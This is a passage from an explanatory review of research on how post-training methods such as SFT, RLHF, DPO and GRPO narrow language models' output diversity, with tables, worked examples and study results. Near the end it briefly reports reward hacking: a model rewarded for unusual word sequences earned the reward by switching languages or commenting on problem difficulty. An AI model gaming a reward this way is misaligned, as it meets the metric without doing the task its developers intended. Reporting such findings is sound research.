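Raising *a* spreads probability over more answers, both by flattening the reference model's distribution and by weakening the effect of reward. If raters have a familiarity bias of strength *α*, the power applied to the reference model's probabilities becomes (*b* + *α*) / *a*, and setting *a* to *b* + *α* cancels the sharpening. Raising *a* also makes low-quality answers more likely.

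Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose how often each point of view should appear, and penalise departures from those proportions. In theory, this changes the balance between points of view without changing the relative odds of answers within each one. They have tested the method in only two small settings.

### Fixed chat formats

Chat models receive each request inside a template that marks the start of the text and the user's and assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether this template reduces the variety of answers. They gave five chat models the same instructions with and without it, on nine tasks such as finishing stories and recommending books. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing it doubled the average difference in meaning between endings to the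 same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38.

Because the weights were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from how the model responds to the format. Yun and colleagues suggest that the model learns to associate the template with a narrow style during fine-tuning. They found that the template lowered the entropy of the model's predictions early in the response, which fits this explanation. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones made the answers only modestly more varied, and even with plain labels such as "user" and "assistant", the answers were less varied than with a bare instruction.

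The effect also occurs without preference training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, one of the five models, was trained with SFT only, and the template narrowed its answers on eight of the nine tasks. Some of the extra variety without the template may be of little use, since a chat model may stray from the task when it receives text in an unfamiliar format. Yun and colleagues found that keeping the format the same between training and use mattered for solving mathematics problems and following precise instructions.

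### Narrowing beyond what the objective asks for

In the task of choosing 1 or 2 at random, both numbers earned the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds at any β. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs by GX-Chen and colleagues, the model ended up giving only one number, usually but not always the one it had favoured before training. Their theorem cannot explain this, because giving only one number was not optimal under the objective.

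The training process can produce such a result. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score for each answer, reinforcement learning raises the scores of equally good answers in proportion to how often the policy already produces them. In the example with correct answers A and B, A's score at first grows 15 times as fast as B's. The last row below shows the result of this simplified training, run with no KL penalty until 99% of answers are correct.

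| | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.01% |
| Policy after simplified training | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The ideal policy triples B's probability, while this training cuts it to a quarter. Any other split between A and B would earn the same average reward, so the shift towards A comes entirely from the path of training. Real training also learns from random samples, so a rarer answer can get ahead by chance early on, which may be why some runs settled on the less likely number. DPO can also concentrate probability through a different mechanism, the squeezing effect.

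Kirk and colleagues trained RLHF summarisers with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that stronger penalties reduced per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. In theory, a stronger penalty should have restored some diversity at the expense of some quality, because the ideal policy approaches the SFT model as β grows, and the SFT model's repeated summaries of one post were much more varied than the RLHF model's.

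This can happen under the odds formula. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation, raising β above 0.132 makes the ideal mixture of the two answers less even. But as β keeps rising, the ideal policy must eventually become as varied as the SFT model, and the results showed no sign of a return to that variety at β = 1.0. The more likely explanation is that training did not reach the ideal policy.

One possible cause is that training gives too little weight to the entropy part of the KL penalty, so a strong penalty mostly pushes the policy towards the answers the SFT model already makes most likely. Giving entropy half its proper weight, for instance, would square and renormalise the SFT model's probabilities, turning a 60/40 split into 69/31 even with no reward. This is conjecture, since Kirk and colleagues left the cause open.

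The RLHF experiments by Dierking and colleagues fit the view that optimisation is at fault. Because each question had only two possible answers, they could calculate the average reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples. A stronger penalty kept the side favoured in training from dominating. The comparison is loose, because the models, tasks and measures all differed.

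A developer can check which kind of narrowing has occurred by computing the log-odds between two answers under the reference model and under the trained policy. At the objective's optimum, the log-odds change by the difference in reward divided by β. Any shift beyond that comes from the optimisation, and changing β may not fix it.

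## How much diversity is lost and whether quality suffers

A model can express one idea in sixteen different wordings, or sixteen ideas in similar wordings, so the size of the loss depends on what counts as a difference. Researchers usually sample several answers to one prompt and compare them in one of these ways:

| Measure | How it works | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Counts the different sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length | The same wording recurs |
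| Embedding diversity | Subtracts the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings from 1 | The answers have similar meanings |
| Contradiction | Uses a separate model to estimate how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other | The answers mostly agree |

Random text would score well on the first two measures, so some researchers count only good answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the number of different valid answers by the total number of answers. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, and the 10 that work do 8 different things. It scores 8/32, or 25%. If a second model also writes 32 programs, and the 24 that work do 15 different things, it scores 15/32, or 47%, even though its working programs repeat each other more often.

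### The loss after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF model's summaries of any one text were much less varied than the SFT model's, in both wording and embeddings. Diversity across inputs, measured with one summary of each text, fell only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model and matched or exceeded SFT on this measure, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain that small drop. The contradiction measure showed no clear difference between the models in either test.

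In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that the measures work poorly on long answers and that RLHF's longer answers distorted the comparison.

Newer results suggest that instruction-following models do lose variety. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each prompt. On average across the four, RLHF lowered embedding diversity from 0.45 to 0.29 on Reddit summaries and from 0.34 to 0.24 on UltraFeedback instructions. With Gemma 2B, raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 restored some diversity but lowered reward somewhat, the opposite of what Kirk and colleagues saw.

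### Which training stage removes the variety

Comparing RLHF with SFT misses any diversity that SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after every stage of training for three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

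| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for more than half of the lost diversity in both model lines that went through all three stages. Preference training is therefore only part of the cause, although DPO clearly reduced the Instruct model's diversity.

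Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to the SFT data. Two related teacher models wrote the Think line's data, so their answers were probably alike, and DPO then had little variety left to remove. But DPO removed 37% of the remaining diversity in the Instruct line and only 11% in the Think line. A smaller starting amount explains this difference in proportions only if DPO hardly narrows a model once its diversity is below some level. The two lines also used different preference pairs.

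Although the Instruct model was less diverse than the base model after SFT, that stage increased diversity. It started from the Think model after its own SFT and raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The new training data came from a wider range of models, which may be why diversity recovered. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

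The RL-Zero models may have stayed diverse because training changed them little, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. The base model solved 56% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test on its first try. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The result is also weak evidence about RLHF, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relies mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

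The diversity measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. The Think model's stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and embedding diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so removing mistakes explained little of it. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another.

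They also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, which lowered accuracy but restored almost no variety. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changes at the time of use alone can't fix it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since they tested only one such change. Another, asking for a list of answers, does bring out more variety.

### Asking for another point of view

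A narrow default does little harm if users can ask for something else. For example, a model can suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it stops when the user says they are vegan. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value, and these models often lost this steerability.

A model might fail to take the requested side because it can't identify which answer fits, or because it can but doesn't comply. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view, showed the model two answers and asked which one matched. Models often lost the ability to identify the matching answer about as fast as they lost steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, they also failed to identify the matching answer.

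They then gave the trained Llama 3.1 models a small amount of SFT on the matching questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. A narrow default and the inability to leave it are therefore separate problems, even if the same training causes both. The result doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the steering failures, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other.

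When steering fails, quality clearly suffers, since the user asks for one thing and gets another. It is less clear how often this happens in deployed chat models, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided data, whereas developers train on many values and tasks at once.

### Similar answers from different companies' models

Different companies' models may also give similar answers, so asking several of them may not give a user much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. The average cosine similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers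 to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

These figures are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of paired answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw figures suggest. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

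Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Changing the prompt raised the measured diversity. The models could therefore still produce rarer images, although five of them supplied many of these by listing several metaphors instead of giving one.

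Neither study compared models before and after preference training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity between companies' models could come from shared training data or from text written by other models, so it is not evidence that preference training made the models similar.

### When narrowing helps and when it hurts

Narrowing a model's range of answers improves its typical answer if the model favours a good one, and makes it worse if the model favours a bad one. If a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and training raises both probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them, the more likely answer becomes even more likely, whether it is good or bad.

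| | Good answer, before | Good answer, after | At least one good answer in 16 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt | 60% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Unfamiliar prompt | 40% | 12% | 86% |

In this example, losing diversity is enough to make the model better on familiar prompts and worse on unfamiliar ones, but only because its most likely answer is good on the familiar prompts and bad on the unfamiliar ones. If that answer is usually good on both, losing diversity helps on both.

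The evidence so far mostly fits the second case. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models did better than SFT on unfamiliar prompts, and the outputs of their RLHF summariser were much less diverse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found the same pattern with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured win rates against human-written summaries of news articles.

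| Training | Embedding diversity | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit posts | 0.46 | 36% |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit posts | 0.24 | 58% |
| SFT on Reddit posts and news | 0.31 | 57% |
| DPO and two related methods on news, with a larger model's summaries as the preferred ones | 0.07–0.08 | 79–83% |
| GRPO on news, with a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs | 0.25 | 80% |

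Only the first two models had never trained on news. DPO halved diversity and raised the win rate on news by 22 points. It also widened the generalisation gap from 24 to 32 points because it improved the Reddit summaries even more.

The last two rows show that low diversity need not be the cause of high quality. GRPO's summaries were about as good as those from DPO and its relatives but three times as diverse, so a high win rate did not require the near-total loss of diversity in the fourth row. The improvement more likely came from the training data, which was from the right domain and a stronger model.

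Win rate also doesn't measure repetition across summaries, one of the main harms of narrowing, because the judge sees a single summary of each article. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on the larger model's text followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses" and going on to what "the author" argues or advises. Only about 0.2% of human-written summaries did. Each templated summary may be fine on its own, but someone who reads fifty of them will notice the repetition.

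### More good answers, but more repeats among them

Shypula and colleagues argue that users care about how many different good answers they can get. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each task from models in the Llama and Tulu families. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test input. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

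Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on both programs and stories. The advantage was large for models trained with reinforcement learning and smaller for DPO models, whose advantage on programs was not statistically significant. The preference-trained models' valid programs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models, but they produced enough additional valid programs to score higher overall.

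The pairwise formula used for programs counts a working program and a broken one as different. As a result, a model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score 52%, while one that wrote the working program all 32 times would score zero. The formula for stories doesn't have this problem and led to the same conclusion, but it multiplies difference by quality, so better stories can raise the score even when they are more alike.

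### The cost to repeated sampling and creative work

Some methods depend on getting different answers from one model. In majority voting, for example, the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer becomes its final answer. With 16 answers per problem, voting raised the Olmo 3 base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because its first answer was already right 93% of the time, compared with about 80% for the base model's vote.

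Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in many other ways, but Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern across the mathematics tests.

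Narrowing can also make a model lose its lead when each model gets several tries. On the HumanEval programming test, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first try (87.7% against 81.2%), but with 16 tries Instruct solved more (98.2% against 95.7%).

Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model's most frequent answer to these questions is often wrong, as in the second row of the table on narrowing.

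In creative writing, the gain in quality and the loss of variety can both be large. A judge preferred stories by the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although embedding diversity had fallen by 63%. The narrower models are better for a user who wants one story, but may not be for someone who needs a hundred different plots.

### Training that rewards diversity

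If lost diversity harms quality, training that preserves diversity should improve answers, and two methods offer a test of this.

Sun and colleagues add a "curiosity" bonus to RLHF. A small network predicts the model's next internal state after each token. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, it receives a bonus that grows with the network's prediction error. The bonus for a choice shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the result, which encourages the model to keep exploring new choices. They trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, with answers scored out of ten by GPT-4.

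| Model | MT-Bench score, RLHF → with bonus | Embedding diversity, RLHF → with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.35 → 5.68 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.75 → 5.96 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.71 → 4.18 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.98 → 6.08 | 0.22 → 0.25 |

All four models improved on the unfamiliar questions, while their reward scores on familiar prompts hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that preserving diversity helps on unseen prompts. But the gains are small for a test of 80 questions, and the bonus changes how the policy explores during training as well as how varied its final answers are. The models also remained less diverse than SFT models in most comparisons.

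In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce DARLING, which multiplies the reward for each answer by a diversity score. The score is based on the share of the other sampled answers that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning, so an answer must be both good and unusual to earn a high reward. The paper compares DARLING with GRPO, which normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, a step DARLING omits. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on 10,000 real user requests.

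| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Reward for unusual word sequences, without rescaling | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING beats ordinary GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and restores all the lost variety. But dropping the rescaling step accounts for 3.8 of those points and adds almost no variety. On creative writing, dropping that step accounts for nearly the whole gain. Rewarding unusual word sequences gave about the same quality as DARLING with far fewer distinct answers. The diversity rewards may have improved quality a little, but quality did not rise consistently with the number of distinct answers.

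The results on competition mathematics are stronger evidence of a causal effect, because the rescaling step made little difference there. Qwen3 4B trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems on the first try and 61.0% within 128 tries, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% when trained with GRPO. The problems were new but of the same kind as those in training, so this did not test prompt shift.

In mathematics, the results depended on the kind of diversity rewarded. Rewarding unusual word sequences lowered first-try accuracy to 22.5%, and the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

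Li and colleagues credit DARLING's gains to better exploration, since a policy that tries more kinds of solution has more chances to find one that works and learn from it. If they are right, variety during training can improve a model's answers even for users who ask for only one answer.
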